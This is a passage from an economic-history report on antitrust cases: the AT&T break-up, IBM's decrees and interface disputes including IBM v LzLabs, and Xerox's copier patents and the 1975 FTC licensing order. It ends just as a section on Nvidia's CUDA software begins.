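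AT&T agreed to this on 8 January 1982. On 1 January 1984 its local operating companies became seven independent regional companies. They had to give all long-distance carriers equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment, so they no longer had a reason to favour Western Electric. Its share of their purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

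Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. After the settlement, patents by American inventors rose by 19 per cent more in Bell's fields, or 1,065 a year. The margin of error is wide, from 7 to 31 per cent. Inventors also explored more varied approaches, and research spending in the industry increased, so the increase in patents probably does not just reflect a greater readiness to file them.

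After the break-up, patenting by Bell and its successors fell by about 107 patents a year, or 24 per cent, but the number of highly cited patents did not fall. Many people had feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Laboratories.

The 1956 and 1982 settlements make a useful comparison because both dealt with the same company and the same closed market. Free licences to Bell's patents barely increased invention in telephones after 1956, but invention rose clearly after the break-up. The comparison is imperfect because the second settlement also imposed the equal-access rule and the ban on manufacturing. The study cannot show how much of the gain came from the change of ownership alone. By 1982 Bell also faced MCI and the device makers that had entered after the Carterfone ruling. Schnitzer and Watzinger think a similar break-up could help in other industries if the dominant company controls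 something its rivals need and those rivals are ready to enter.

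## IBM: control of machine interfaces

On 25 January 1956, the day after the Bell decree, a federal court in New York entered a consent decree against International Business Machines (IBM). IBM dominated the market for machines that processed punched cards, which large businesses and government offices used for payrolls, bills and statistics. The decree opened IBM's patents to competitors, much as the Bell decree had opened AT&T's. Within a decade, though, IBM drew more control from the connections between its computers, the devices attached to them and the programs its customers had written than it had from patents.

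### Leased machines and tied cards

A punched card stored data, such as a customer's account number and balance, as a pattern of holes in stiff paper. IBM's machines sorted the cards, added up the figures and printed the results. IBM would lease these machines but not sell them, and its leases allowed customers to use only cards made by IBM.

The tie let IBM charge heavy users more. An insurer and a small factory might pay the same rent, but the insurer used many more cards. The tie also closed the easiest way into the business. Cards were far simpler to make than the machines, but a printer who made good ones had few potential customers.

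The US government sued IBM and its competitor Remington Rand in March 1932. In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp*, the trial judge, Woolsey (1935), ruled for the government, and IBM appealed. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1936 decision, *International Machines Corp. v. U. S*, IBM argued that its patents covered both the cards and the machines, and that unsuitable cards would make the machines work badly and cause IBM to lose its customers' goodwill.

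Justice Stone, writing for the Court, rejected both arguments. The Clayton Act of 1914 restricted such lease conditions whether or not the machinery was patented. IBM could protect quality by setting specifications for cards and warning customers about bad ones, without making them buy its own. The federal government already paid a higher rent to make its own cards for the IBM machines it leased, apparently without trouble.

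A decree published by the U.S. Department of Justice also barred IBM from getting around this ruling by charging lower rent to customers who bought its cards or higher rent to those who did not.

IBM seems to have kept most of the card business anyway. Twenty years later, the 1956 decree still addressed the possibility that IBM owned more than half of the country's card-making capacity.

### The 1956 decree

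The government filed its second suit against IBM on 21 January 1952. The settlement, *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), covered electronic computers as well as punched-card machines.

IBM now had to sell its machines as well as lease them, and the sale terms could not be substantially better for IBM than the lease terms. It also had to pay its sales staff at least as much for a sale as for a lease. For 18 months, customers could buy the machines they were already leasing for the price of a new one, less 10 per cent for each full year of age. If a new machine cost $50,000, a four-year-old one could cost no more than $30,000. Leasing companies later bought IBM computers and rented them out more cheaply than IBM did.

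Owners could also choose who repaired their machines. IBM had to sell spare parts on reasonable terms to owners and independent repair companies, and to offer those companies training for five years.

Anyone could use IBM's patents on cards and card-making machinery free of charge. For five years, IBM had to offer up to 30 card presses a year to would-be card makers who could not get them elsewhere. After seven years, it had to sell any card-making capacity above half the national total, unless it could convince the court that the market had become competitive or that the sale was unnecessary.

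For computers and other machines, IBM could charge a reasonable royalty on its existing patents and on those it acquired in the next five years. If an applicant rejected IBM's figure, the court could set one, and IBM had to prove that its own was reasonable. The applicant could use the patents in the meantime. IBM also had to teach licensees how to make cards and punched-card machines. This duty did not extend to electronic computers, which were about to replace punched-card technology.

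Under the term most useful to later rivals, IBM could not stop customers from altering its machines or connecting other equipment to them, although it could guard against changes that made maintenance much more expensive. Users of Bell's telephones did not get a comparable right until the Carterfone ruling of 1968. An attached device works only if its maker knows which signals the machine uses, and none of these terms stopped IBM from changing those signals.

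### System/360

In the early 1960s IBM sold several lines of computers that could not run one another's programs. Customers who outgrew a small machine often had to rewrite their software to move to a larger one, which gave them less reason to stay with IBM. Honeywell took advantage of this in 1963 with a computer that could run converted programs from IBM's popular 1401.

System/360, which IBM announced in April 1964, was a single family of computers ranging from small to very large. The models had different circuits and speeds but shared a basic set of instructions, so a program written for one could generally run on a larger one. They also shared a standard connection for disks, tapes and printers. The processor sent data through a channel to a control unit, which translated the processor's commands into movements of the disk or tape.

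Customers could now upgrade without rewriting their programs, and they accumulated more software with every year they stayed with IBM. Much of that software depended on IBM's operating system, the program that manages a computer's memory, files and attached devices. This gave IBM the kind of hold over its customers that Alder had over mills with large libraries of glove patterns. IBM's current mainframes (large computers for work such as banking transactions) are descended from these machines and still run many such programs. O'Farrell (2025), in the English High Court judgment *IBM United Kingdom Limited v LzLabs GmbH*, lists continued support for older applications among their features.

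However, a common interface also helped rivals. Before System/360, a company that copied the connection to one IBM computer could sell only to owners of that model. With System/360, one design could fit machines across the family.

### Plug-compatible rivals

By the late 1960s, companies such as Telex and Memorex were selling tape and disk drives that a customer could plug into an IBM computer in place of IBM's. These companies could buy an IBM drive, take it apart and measure the signals in its cable. They also hired people who already knew what the signals were. In 1967 a dozen engineers left IBM's laboratory in San Jose, California, to start a disk company, whose products Telex sold.

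Copying the processor took longer. Gene Amdahl, one of System/360's chief designers, left IBM in 1970, and his new company delivered its first computer in 1975. The machine followed IBM's instruction set closely enough to run IBM's operating system and customers' own programs unchanged. Customers therefore did not have to rewrite their software, but they still depended on IBM for the operating system.

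IBM responded by changing its products, prices and contracts. In some models of System/370, which followed System/360 in 1970, it moved the control unit for disks into the processor's cabinet, so a rival's disk drive could no longer connect at the same point. IBM also had little reason to publish the details of a new connection early, and without them a rival might have to wait until it could get one of the new machines.

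In 1971 IBM offered discounts of 8 per cent on one-year leases of disks, tapes and printers, and 16 per cent on two-year leases, with penalties for returning the equipment early. The 1956 decree had limited long leases, but only until 1966. Soon after announcing the discounts, IBM raised the price of its processors, which did not yet have plug-compatible rivals. A customer's total bill might hardly change, but a company that made only disks had to match the discount and could not make up the loss elsewhere.

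### What a changed interface costs a rival

Suppose a disk maker spends $3.6 million developing a drive that fits IBM's computers. It rents the drive for $400 a month, while IBM charges $500 for its own, and each drive costs $250 a month to build and service. If 1,000 customers each keep one for three years, the disk maker earns $150 a month on each, or $5.4 million. Subtracting the development cost leaves a profit of $1.8 million.

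After the first year, IBM starts delivering a new processor with a different connection. Half of the customers upgrade and return their drives. The disk maker gets the new processor, spends $600,000 and a year adapting its drive, and wins all of these customers back for the third year. Besides the cost of the redesign, it has lost 500 rentals for 12 months, or $900,000. Its drive is as good as before, but its profit falls to $300,000.

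If IBM also cuts its disk rent by $50 a month from the second year and the disk maker matches the cut, the disk maker loses another $900,000, leaving it with an overall loss of $600,000. IBM also gives up $50 a month on its disks, but it can recover the money by charging more for the processor. An investor who expects this may decline to fund the disk maker at all.

### IBM's defence

IBM said it had redesigned its products to make them better and cheaper. Building the control unit into the processor, for example, removed the need for a separate cabinet, power supply and set of cables. IBM also argued that its rivals had avoided much of the cost of research by copying its products, and could hardly demand that it stop improving them.

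The best result for a rival came in 1973, when a federal judge in Oklahoma awarded Telex about $350 million, largely because of IBM's pricing and new disk and tape products. He later cut the award to about $260 million. An appeals court overturned it in January 1975, treating IBM's actions as ordinary competition. The court also upheld most of an award to IBM, because Telex had obtained trade secrets by hiring IBM's employees. Telex then dropped its case in return for IBM giving up its award.

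Judges in later cases also mostly accepted IBM's explanation. California Computer Products, another disk maker, complained about the built-in control unit. In 1979 an appeals court found that the design had reduced costs and held that IBM had no duty to design its products so that rivals could survive. In Memorex's case, the trial judge declined to choose between designs that engineers could reasonably defend.

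In the Transamerica case, also in 1979, a judge in California was less willing to defer to IBM. He held that a monopolist's design change could be illegal if it restricted competition unreasonably, and he criticised IBM for deliberately limiting the speed of one connection. But he ruled for IBM because he found that it lacked monopoly power.

The courts had good reason to be cautious, since a rule against harmful redesigns could have kept computers at their 1964 design. But a redesign can both lower costs and exclude rivals, and IBM could have saved money on cabinets and cables without keeping the new connection secret. A duty to publish interface details would have left IBM free to redesign its machines and shortened the period in which rivals had nothing to sell.

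### The 1969 case and the unbundling of software

The US government had meanwhile brought its own case in January 1969. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995) summarises the allegations. The government accused IBM of including software in the price of the computer, which left independent software companies competing with something that looked free. It also accused IBM of selling "fighting machines", products that IBM expected to earn unusually low profits and aimed at markets where it was losing ground. The allegations also came to include manipulating interfaces to harm rivals.

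Another allegation was that IBM announced some computers before it could expect to deliver them on time, so that customers would wait instead of buying a competitor's. Control Data, which made very fast scientific computers, had made a similar complaint in a private suit in December 1968. IBM settled that suit in 1973, partly by selling Control Data the data-processing subsidiary that the 1956 decree had required it to set up.

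In June 1969 IBM announced that it would charge separately for most new software, training and engineering help, and it cut its hardware prices by 3 per cent. The government's suit probably influenced the decision, although the rising cost of writing software also gave IBM a reason to charge for it. Independent companies could now compete against separately priced products. But IBM also began to license its programs under separate contracts, and the terms of one such contract later gave it a new way to stop a rival.

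The government wanted to break IBM up. The trial began in 1975 and was still going on when William Baxter, the official also responsible for the AT&T case, dismissed it on 8 January 1982, the day AT&T agreed to a settlement that would break it up. Baxter said that IBM still had a very large market share and might have a monopoly, but he thought it had gained that share legally. He called the evidence that IBM had kept it unlawfully "very, very weak".

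The 1995 memorandum plays down the dismissal because the department was then trying to keep the 1956 decree in force. But it correctly notes that Baxter refused IBM's request to end the decree. The dismissal also did not settle whether IBM's redesigns had harmed competition, since Baxter dropped the case before the judge could rule.

The two 1982 decisions were less contradictory than they may look. AT&T's rivals needed local telephone lines that only AT&T's companies could provide, while IBM's rivals were already selling disks, tapes and processors that worked with IBM's equipment, though IBM could make this expensive for them.

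### The European undertaking of 1984

The European Commission had opened its own competition case against IBM in 1980. In August 1984 it suspended the case in return for IBM's promise to give competitors the information they needed to connect their products to System/370. IBM would generally disclose a new hardware interface within four months of announcing the product in Europe, or when the product became available if that was sooner. IBM also agreed to offer its processors with little or no main memory, so that customers could buy memory from other suppliers.

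In the disk example, suppose IBM announces the new processor a year before the first delivery. If it publishes the details of the connection four months after the announcement, the disk maker can start work eight months before delivery and have its new drive ready four months after delivery. The disk maker loses 500 rentals for four months instead of 12, and its profit is $900,000 instead of $300,000. IBM keeps a four-month lead and all the savings from its redesign.

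Some companies valued such information enough to seek it illegally. In 1982 the FBI arrested employees of Hitachi, which made IBM-compatible computers, after the company paid undercover agents several hundred thousand dollars for confidential IBM documents. Hitachi pleaded guilty the next year.

The undertaking was not permanent. IBM gave notice in 1994 that it would withdraw, and the promise ended in 1995.

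### The end of the 1956 decree

By then IBM was also asking an American court to end the 1956 decree. The parties agreed to drop many of its terms in January 1996. The rest applied only to the System/390, the mainframe line descended from System/360, and the smaller AS/400. In April 1997, in *United States v. International Business Machines Corp*, Judge Griesa (1997) approved a plan to phase out the remaining terms by July 2000 for the AS/400 and July 2001 for the System/390.

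Griesa found that IBM's market power had almost disappeared over 40 years and that customers would buy other computers if IBM's became too expensive to own. An association of independent repair companies objected because it feared that IBM would stop selling them spare parts, or would license its operating system only to customers who also paid IBM for repairs. Griesa replied that most parts came from dismantled machines and that IBM would not want to annoy its customers.

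This argument was convincing for computers in general, but less so for customers with decades of mainframe software. In 2000 Amdahl and Hitachi decided to stop making IBM-compatible mainframes, partly because keeping up with IBM's new 64-bit design would have been expensive. Concerns about spare parts also returned, and in 2011 the European Commission accepted IBM's promise to supply mainframe parts and technical information to independent repair companies for five years.

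### The personal computer

IBM lost control of the personal computer much faster. A small team in Florida brought its first model to market in August 1981, after about a year of work, by buying most of the parts from other companies. Intel supplied the processor and Microsoft the operating system, and both were free to sell to IBM's competitors. IBM also published the circuit diagrams and the start-up code in a technical manual, so that other companies could write programs and make expansion cards for the machine.

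The start-up code, known as the BIOS, was the main part a competitor could not buy. It checked the computer when the user switched it on, and gave programs a standard way to use the keyboard, screen and disks. Copyright protected the text of IBM's code but not the functions it performed, so a competitor could write its own version provided it did not copy IBM's text.

Compaq, founded in 1982 by three former Texas Instruments managers, used a clean-room copy written by programmers who had never seen IBM's code. This precaution was more important because IBM had published the code in a manual, and any programmer who had read it might later be accused of copying. Compaq announced its first compatible computer that November.

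Phoenix Technologies began selling its clean-room BIOS to other manufacturers in 1984, so new companies no longer had to develop their own. IBM sued Eagle and Corona that year for following its code too closely, and both agreed to replace their code.

In 1986 Compaq started selling a computer with Intel's new 386 processor, months before IBM did. This showed that IBM no longer led the development of even the standard it had created.

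IBM tried to regain control in April 1987 with a new range, the PS/2. Most models had Micro Channel, a new connector for expansion cards. It carried data faster than the old one, and users no longer had to set switches on each card, but existing cards did not fit. IBM also held patents on Micro Channel and asked for royalties of up to 5 per cent of the price of a computer that used it, as well as payment for past use of its older patents.

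In September 1988 Compaq and eight other manufacturers announced a rival design that accepted both old and new cards. Zenith, whose lawsuit had helped end RCA's package royalties, owned one of the nine companies. The rival design sold mainly in more expensive machines, while most buyers stayed with the original connector, which met their needs. IBM returned to the original connector in some models, and a connector from Intel replaced all three designs in the 1990s.

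Micro Channel was probably a bigger technical improvement than some of the mainframe redesigns, but IBM could not make customers accept it. Mainframe customers who wanted IBM's newest processor had to take whatever connection came with it. IBM had also set the personal computer standard, but Intel and Microsoft owned the parts of it that were hardest to replace, so buyers could get Intel's newest processor and Microsoft's software from Compaq with the old connector.

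### IBM v LzLabs

O'Farrell writes that IBM is now the only company that makes and supplies new mainframes. LzLabs, a Swiss company founded in 2011, tried to free customers from IBM's machines. Its product lets programs written for an IBM mainframe run on ordinary computers, even if the customer has only the machine-readable versions. It translates the programs' instructions, replaces the IBM software services they rely on, and converts the customer's data. One customer was the telephone company Swisscom, according to Data Center Dynamics' *IBM wins court battle with LzLabs over mainframe trade secrets*.

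Earlier workarounds had been less complete. Hercules, a program that two developers created in 1998, imitated the mainframe's hardware but not the IBM software that customers' programs relied on. In 2009 a company called Neon offered a way to move work to cheaper processors inside the mainframe and sued IBM under antitrust law. It settled in 2011 after one of its employees admitted taking IBM's code apart and destroying evidence. Neon's founder, John Moores, financed LzLabs within months.

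To match IBM's software, LzLabs needed to compare results on a real mainframe. Its British subsidiary, Winsopia, bought a second-hand one in 2013 and licensed IBM's programs. The licence prohibited reverse engineering, including turning machine-readable code back into a form people could study, except where the law allowed it regardless of any contract.

LzLabs set up a clean room to stay within these terms. Developers in Switzerland sent written requests to Winsopia, whose staff ran the tests and removed IBM's material before replying. At first the two groups could not be in the same building. In March 2014 Moores complained that the separation wasted time and money, and LzLabs began to relax the rules. By June 2015 its developers could work on the mainframe itself to help test code they had already written.

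English law gives software users some rights that a licence cannot take away. They can run a program to study how it responds, then write another program that does the same things. They can also convert its code into readable form if they cannot otherwise make a separate program work with it. These rights come from a European directive that Britain wrote into its own copyright law.

The parties disagreed about which interfaces these rights covered. Suppose a customer's payroll program requests a file from the operating system, and one part of the operating system passes the request to another. A replacement operating system has to accept the same request and return the same file, but it can handle the steps in between differently. IBM accepted that competitors could imitate the connection between the customer's program and the operating system, while LzLabs also wanted to study connections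 and pieces of IBM's code further inside. O'Farrell held that the answer depended on what LzLabs had studied, how it had done so and whether it needed the information to make the programs work together, and that calling something an interface was not enough to settle it.

In March 2025, after a 33-day trial, she found that Winsopia had breached the licence in 41 of the 51 instances IBM alleged. It had taken IBM's programs apart and passed IBM's code to LzLabs, and the directive did not excuse this. She held LzLabs and Moores liable for causing the breaches, and found that the defendants had deliberately concealed what they were doing. IBM's claims against two LzLabs executives and another subsidiary failed.

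The defendants asked to appeal on 35 grounds, and the Court of Appeal refused. Coulson (2025) explained the refusal in July 2025 in *LZLabs Gmbh & Ors v IBM UK Limited*. In his view, watching how a program behaves is entirely different from taking it apart. IBM also did not need to show that LzLabs's product contained copied code, because it had sued for breach of contract rather than copyright infringement.

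That distinction could make compatible products harder to develop. The makers of compatible personal computers could study a published manual and a machine they had bought. LzLabs needed a licence to test against IBM's software, and the licence restricted how it could study that software. But Coulson said the case depended on its own facts, which were unusually bad for LzLabs. A rival that keeps its clean room intact and only observes how the programs behave would have a much stronger defence.

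The trial judge ordered LzLabs, Winsopia and Moores to hand over or destroy the IBM programs at issue and to pay £20 million towards IBM's legal costs. She also restricted the use of LzLabs's product, but that order was on hold while an appeal remained possible. The court had not yet decided the damages by May 2025, according to the law firm Jones Day's commentary *UK Court Rules on Reverse Engineering of Mainframe Software* (2025). IBM had also sued LzLabs for patent infringement in Texas in 2022, asking the court to stop the company from selling products that used IBM's inventions.

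## Xerox: a wall of patents around the plain-paper copier

Xerox relied on patents to protect its copiers. It could not protect them through an interface, as IBM did with its mainframes, because they ran no customer programs and did not connect to other companies' equipment. From 1960 to 1970 Xerox and its affiliates were the only companies in the world that made automatic copiers for ordinary paper.

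### How Xerox acquired the process

Chester Carlson, an American patent attorney, worked out a dry method of copying documents in the 1930s. The method, later called xerography, uses a surface that holds an electric charge in the dark and loses it in the light. A copier charges the surface and reflects light off the page onto it. Only the white areas of the page reflect the light, so the charge remains where the page has ink. Toner, a powder with the opposite charge, sticks to those places. The copier then transfers the toner to a sheet of paper, melts it on and cleans the surface for the next copy.

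In a simpler version, electrofax, the paper itself has a light-sensitive coating. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut in *SCM Corp. v. Xerox Corp.*, electrofax machines cost less to build, but the coated paper was expensive, so plain-paper copying was cheaper for customers who made many copies.

Carlson had great trouble finding a backer. The Second Circuit's *SCM Corporation v. Xerox Corporation* (1981) records eighteen attempts between 1940 and 1944, three of them rejected by IBM. In 1944 the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation, took on the invention and began to improve it. Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper in Rochester, New York, obtained a licence from Battelle in 1947. It agreed to pay 8 per cent of its sales and $25,000 a year for research. The licence became exclusive in 1948, on condition that Haloid tried to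 find other companies to take sublicences.

In 1956 Haloid bought the patents outright, mainly with 55,000 of its own shares. It received Carlson's four basic patents at once and Battelle's improvement patents in 1959. It could also claim Battelle's future patents in the field as long as it kept paying for research there. In *Van Dyk Research Corp. v. Xerox Corp.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey found that one purpose of the deal was to save cash, since Haloid no longer owed the 8 per cent royalty. The deal also ended Haloid's duty to look for sublicensees, a duty that might have given competitors access to the process.

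Haloid's first automatic copier, the 914, reached customers in March 1960, and the company renamed itself Xerox the next year. Its revenue rose from $47 million in 1960 to $1.7 billion in 1970. IBM had missed another chance in 1958, when it considered making and selling the 914 and declined.

### Refusals, leases and lawsuits

Xerox eventually held more than 2,000 patents on its copiers, according to Mamrak's *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (2023). It licensed some of them for coated-paper machines and asked in return for royalties and rights to the licensee's own inventions, including any that concerned plain-paper copying. A licensee that found a better way to copy onto plain paper would therefore have helped Xerox too.

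Xerox gave no plain-paper copier licences to companies outside its own group. SCM, a large maker of coated-paper copiers, asked for one every year from 1964 until at least 1969, and Xerox always refused. Xerox's president said in 1969, "It's clear that we don't want to license until we have to". Mamrak thinks Xerox probably expected to lose more profit to a new competitor than it could earn from royalties.

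Xerox leased its copiers instead of selling them. The 914 cost more than $2,000 to make, while most competing machines sold for a few hundred dollars, so few customers would have paid the full price for an unfamiliar product. Xerox charged a low monthly minimum plus a fee for each copy, and customers could cancel on fifteen days' notice. Customers could therefore leave easily, but a new competitor needed a lot of capital to match the offer. If it leased out 5,000 machines that cost $2,500 each to build, it would have to spend $12.5 million before it earned much rent.

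From 1968 Xerox also gave discounts based on a customer's total copying on its machines. Rivals' coated-paper machines could compete only for light use. A customer that rented one for an office that made few copies might therefore lose part of its discount on the heavy-use machines that only Xerox could supply.

When IBM introduced a plain-paper copier in April 1970, Xerox immediately sued it for patent infringement. Xerox also sued Litton Industries, which entered the market in 1972. Xerox's chief executive said that year that IBM's copier had had very little effect on the company's revenue and profits.

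### Why the patents outlasted Carlson's

Carlson's basic patents were granted between November 1940 and September 1944. Each lasted 17 years, so the last one expired in September 1961, eighteen months after the first 914 reached a customer. Yet Xerox had no competitor in plain-paper copiers for another eight years.

Once the patents had expired, anyone could charge a plate, expose it and dust it with powder. But it had taken more than twenty years to turn these steps into a machine that an office worker could run at the push of a button, and later patents covered many of the solutions. Of the seven dominant patents that Xerox owned in 1966, five came from Battelle's scientists. The other two were Carlson's and must have been later than the four basic patents.

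Even a patent on a small improvement could cause a competitor serious trouble. Hirakura's *Systematic Survey on Copier Technology in Japan* describes a copier that the Japanese company Ricoh released in 1972. It fixed the toner with hot rollers, which needed a coating of silicone oil to keep the paper from sticking. Xerox had a patent on applying the oil. With the release date approaching, Ricoh left the oil out, and paper wrapped around the rollers. Ricoh had to rely on its repair staff to keep the machines running.

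A large collection of patents can also deter competitors even when most of the patents are weak. Suppose a new copier might infringe 50 patents, and each has only a 4 per cent chance of standing up in court and covering the machine. The copier's maker has a 96 per cent chance of winning a case over any one patent, but if the cases are independent, its chance of winning all 50 is only about 13 per cent (0.96^50). The cases would be related, so the chance could be better, but the company would still have to pay for the defence.

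Van Dyk, a small New Jersey company developing a plain-paper copier, explained this risk to investors in its 1969 prospectus. The company said that Xerox had more than 1,000 patents on xerography, so many that the underwriter had not investigated whether the new machine infringed any. It warned that a lawsuit could use up its money and scare off dealers and customers before any court ruled. The offering still raised more than $2.1 million.

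### Canon's own process

The Japanese camera maker Canon looked for a way around Xerox's patents. Canon's *Landmark moments in intellectual property history* says people at the time thought nobody could build a plain-paper copier without infringing them. Xerox had more than 600 patents in Japan, including some on methods it did not use in its own machine.

In 1962 Canon hired Hiroshi Tanaka, an engineer from a photographic company that had given up on copiers. Tanaka promised to build a plain-paper machine, and in August 1965 Canon applied for a patent on a different way of forming the image. It called the method NP, for "new process".

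Canon covered the light-sensitive layer with a hard insulating layer. The machine first gave the outer surface a positive charge, which drew negative charge to the boundary between the two layers. It then projected the document onto the surface while an alternating current removed charge from the outside. The amount of charge left at each spot depended on whether the spot was light or dark. Finally, the machine lit the whole surface, which left a pattern that toner could develop. In Carlson's method, by contrast, light alone removed the charge from a surface with no insulating cover.

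The patent office accepted that the process differed from Carlson's. Another Japanese company, Katsuragawa Electric, had filed an application for a similar process using direct current ten months before Canon filed its own. Engineers argued at conferences over whether Canon had simply changed the current.

Canon demonstrated the process in April 1968 and said it would sell a copier that year. Its share price rose 50 per cent within a week. But the NP-1100 did not go on sale until 1970, eight years after Tanaka's arrival. The process was more complicated than Carlson's and needed a more expensive drum. *Development of NP Electrophotographic System* (Watanabe, Murasawa and colleagues, 2012) reports that the process was also sensitive to its surroundings, so Canon had to develop a sensor to measure and control the charge.

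The work produced at least one invention that was better than Xerox's equivalent. Xerox cleaned its delicate drum with a rabbit-fur brush, whereas the hard insulation on Canon's drum could withstand a rubber blade. Canon patented the blade and later licensed it to many other manufacturers.

The NP-1100 was not a success. Canon's copier business began to grow quickly only in 1972, with a cheaper model that used liquid toner. Canon eventually returned to Carlson's method, which suggests that its engineers had chosen the new process mainly to avoid Xerox's patents. Konica avoided the patents in a different way. Its 1971 machine formed the image on a reusable sheet with the same inexpensive zinc oxide coating as electrofax paper, then transferred the toner to plain paper.

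### The 1975 order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Xerox at the end of 1972. Of the 25 companies in the American copier market, only Xerox, IBM and Litton offered plain-paper machines, and Xerox had about 95 per cent of the revenue from them.

*Industry structure investigations* (Goetz and Schwartz, 1981) summarises the FTC's main charge that Xerox had collected patents so extensive, complex and obscure that they eliminated effective competition. The FTC also alleged that Xerox kept some patents only to deny the technology to competitors. It objected to Xerox's lease-only policy, tied maintenance and discounts, and wanted the company to separate from its British and Japanese affiliates.

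Xerox denied the allegations but settled in July 1975. The consent order required it to license all its copier patents, at home and abroad, to anyone who asked, including its affiliates' patents and any new ones it obtained until 1981. Each licensee could use three patents free. For the rest, Xerox could charge a reasonable royalty of no more than 1.5 per cent of the licensee's copier revenue, however many patents it used. By comparison, RCA had charged 7½ per cent for its patent package in the 1920s.

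Xerox also had to drop its infringement suits, but it could ask licensees for rights to their own copier patents. It kept its affiliates and all its pricing policies except one discount for very large customers. Mamrak cites the economist Timothy Bresnahan, who thought the FTC was right to focus on the patents because the pricing practices resulted from Xerox's monopoly rather than causing it.

### SCM and Van Dyk go to court

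SCM sued Xerox in July 1973 and claimed more than $500 million for the years when it could not get a licence. The trial took fourteen months. The jury found that by 1969 Xerox had wilfully acquired or maintained a monopoly, and that the 1956 deal with Battelle unreasonably restrained trade. It put SCM's losses at $37.1 million, which antitrust law would have tripled to $111.3 million. But it also found that SCM could have avoided all these losses by suing earlier.

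Judge Newman refused to award the money. He reasoned that a patent is a right to exclude others and would be worth much less if its owner risked triple damages whenever it refused a license. He also pointed out that nobody was selling an office copier based on Carlson's invention when Xerox bought the patents. Inventors often need to sell their patents to a company that will take the risk of developing a product, and fewer would do so if success could make the purchase illegal.

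Newman left open the possibility that a court could order a monopolist to license its patents in future. In 1981 the Second Circuit upheld the result on the broader ground that nothing Xerox had done with its patents contributed to an antitrust violation, and it did not rule on Newman's distinction between damages and future licences.

SCM also failed to win damages for Xerox's volume discount. The jury found the discount illegal and awarded $230,874, but Newman set the award aside because the jury had no reasonable basis for the amount.

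Van Dyk, whose copier went on sale in 1973, argued that Xerox's patents and leases had made it impossible to raise enough capital. Judge Lacey rejected this explanation. Investors had bought Van Dyk's shares in 1969 and again in 1972, both times after reading about the patents. Some lenders had been worried about Xerox, but Lacey attributed this to Xerox's success. Van Dyk's machine also cost more than twice as much to make as the older Xerox model it resembled, and it lacked features that customers wanted.

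Lacey's findings show that the patents did not deter every investor. But Van Dyk is an imperfect test of whether they kept companies out of the market, since companies that gave up on plain-paper copying because of the patents had no share offering for a court to examine.

The FTC had thus obtained by settlement the licensing obligation that SCM could not establish in court. A company that wants a patent licence from a dominant rival cannot count on a judge to order one, particularly if the rival acquired the patent before dominating the market.

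### What the licences did for invention

Mamrak measured the order's effect by counting American patent applications from companies other than Xerox. The study compared narrow fields of technology where the order opened a large share of the patents with related fields where it opened few or none, an approach similar to that of Moser and Voena's study of the German chemical patents.

The order led to an estimated 160 additional applications a year, an increase of about 1.4 per cent. Xerox and its subsidiaries filed 16 to 30 fewer a year than Mamrak would have expected without the order, but the overall effect was positive. Other companies also began to cite the licensed Xerox patents more often.

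Almost all of the increase came from established Japanese companies that already had many copier patents. Small firms and start-ups did not increase their patenting. After the Bell decree, by contrast, most of the increase came from young and small inventors. Copiers may have been harder for newcomers because a working machine combines optics, chemistry, electronics and paper handling, and Japan's camera makers already knew much of this.

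The Japanese companies' patents more often contained words associated with small machines and covered a wider range of technologies. IBM and Kodak had competed with Xerox for customers who made large numbers of copies. Canon, Ricoh and others sold cheaper desktop machines to offices that Xerox had largely neglected.

The estimate of 160 comes from the 2023 working paper. Mamrak published the study in the *Journal of Industrial Economics* in 2026. *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), a summary by Charles River Associates, the consulting firm where Mamrak now works, reports the same pattern, with no significant change among American companies. The working paper emphasised that patents had been the main barrier to entry. The summary draws a more limited lesson, that licensing also depends on entrants being well placed to use the technology. Free access to Bell's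 patents had done little for telephone makers because they still could not sell to Bell's operating companies, whereas anyone with a good copier could sell it to an office.

Some of the increase might have happened without the order. Canon and Konica were selling plain-paper copiers before 1972 and had strong reasons to keep improving them. But Mamrak found no sign that the affected fields were already growing faster before 1975, which makes it less likely that the whole increase would have happened anyway.

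### What ended the monopoly

Competitors who worked around Xerox's patents or risked a lawsuit ended its complete monopoly in 1970, five years before the order, but Xerox still took about 95 per cent of American plain-paper revenue in 1972. The expiry of Carlson's patents had weakened Xerox even less on its own. The order removed the threat of lawsuits for everyone at once, and more than a dozen companies entered the American market during the 1970s. The order probably also helped Canon, which signed a cross-licence with Xerox in 1978. By then Xerox could no longer refuse a licence, and Canon had patents of its own to offer.

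Xerox's own decisions made it easier for rivals to enter the market. It spent about $300 million developing the 9200 and preparing to produce it. The copier was designed for large organisations and made 120 copies a minute. Hirakura, a former Ricoh engineer, saw it at a Tokyo trade show and thought Japanese manufacturers were far behind. But most offices did not need such a machine, and Hirakura estimates that it would have sold for more than twenty times the price of a Japanese desktop copier.

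Critics say that the order gave an American industry to Japan. The Washington think tank ITIF claims in *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025) that Xerox's American market share fell from about 95 per cent to less than 14 per cent within four years. These figures may count machines sold rather than revenue, because Judge Newman still described Xerox as the world leader in plain-paper copiers in 1978. Mamrak's results still partly support the critics, because the order increased Japanese companies' patenting but had no clear effect on that of American companies.

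But American companies could get the same licences, and most of those that entered chose to compete where Xerox was strongest. Mamrak argues that American buyers gained from lower prices and better machines regardless of who made them. According to Hirakura, Japanese copiers in 1990 weighed an eighth as much as those of 1970 and cost a quarter as much. Some of that improvement would have come without the order, but probably later.

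The objection is stronger for a government that wants a domestic supplier for reasons other than price, as the US Navy did in radio. Letting Xerox refuse to license its patents would still have been an expensive way to secure a domestic supplier, because every office would have paid more for its copies. Canon had also already shown that a foreign company could get around the patents.

The companies that got past Xerox's patents later built patent thickets of their own. In 1982 Canon released a personal copier whose drum and toner came in a cartridge that users could replace. As many as 470 patents covered the parts of the cartridge around the drum. Hirakura lists such layers of patents among the reasons why copier development has not moved from Japan to South Korea, Taiwan or China.

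## Nvidia: a proprietary software standard for AI chips

Nvidia supplies most of the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Its programming software, CUDA, is free to download but works only with Nvidia's chips, and AI programmers have been writing CUDA code for well over a decade. The closest precedent is IBM, whose changes to its mainframe interfaces left makers of compatible disks struggling to keep up.

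### From the chip to the AI framework

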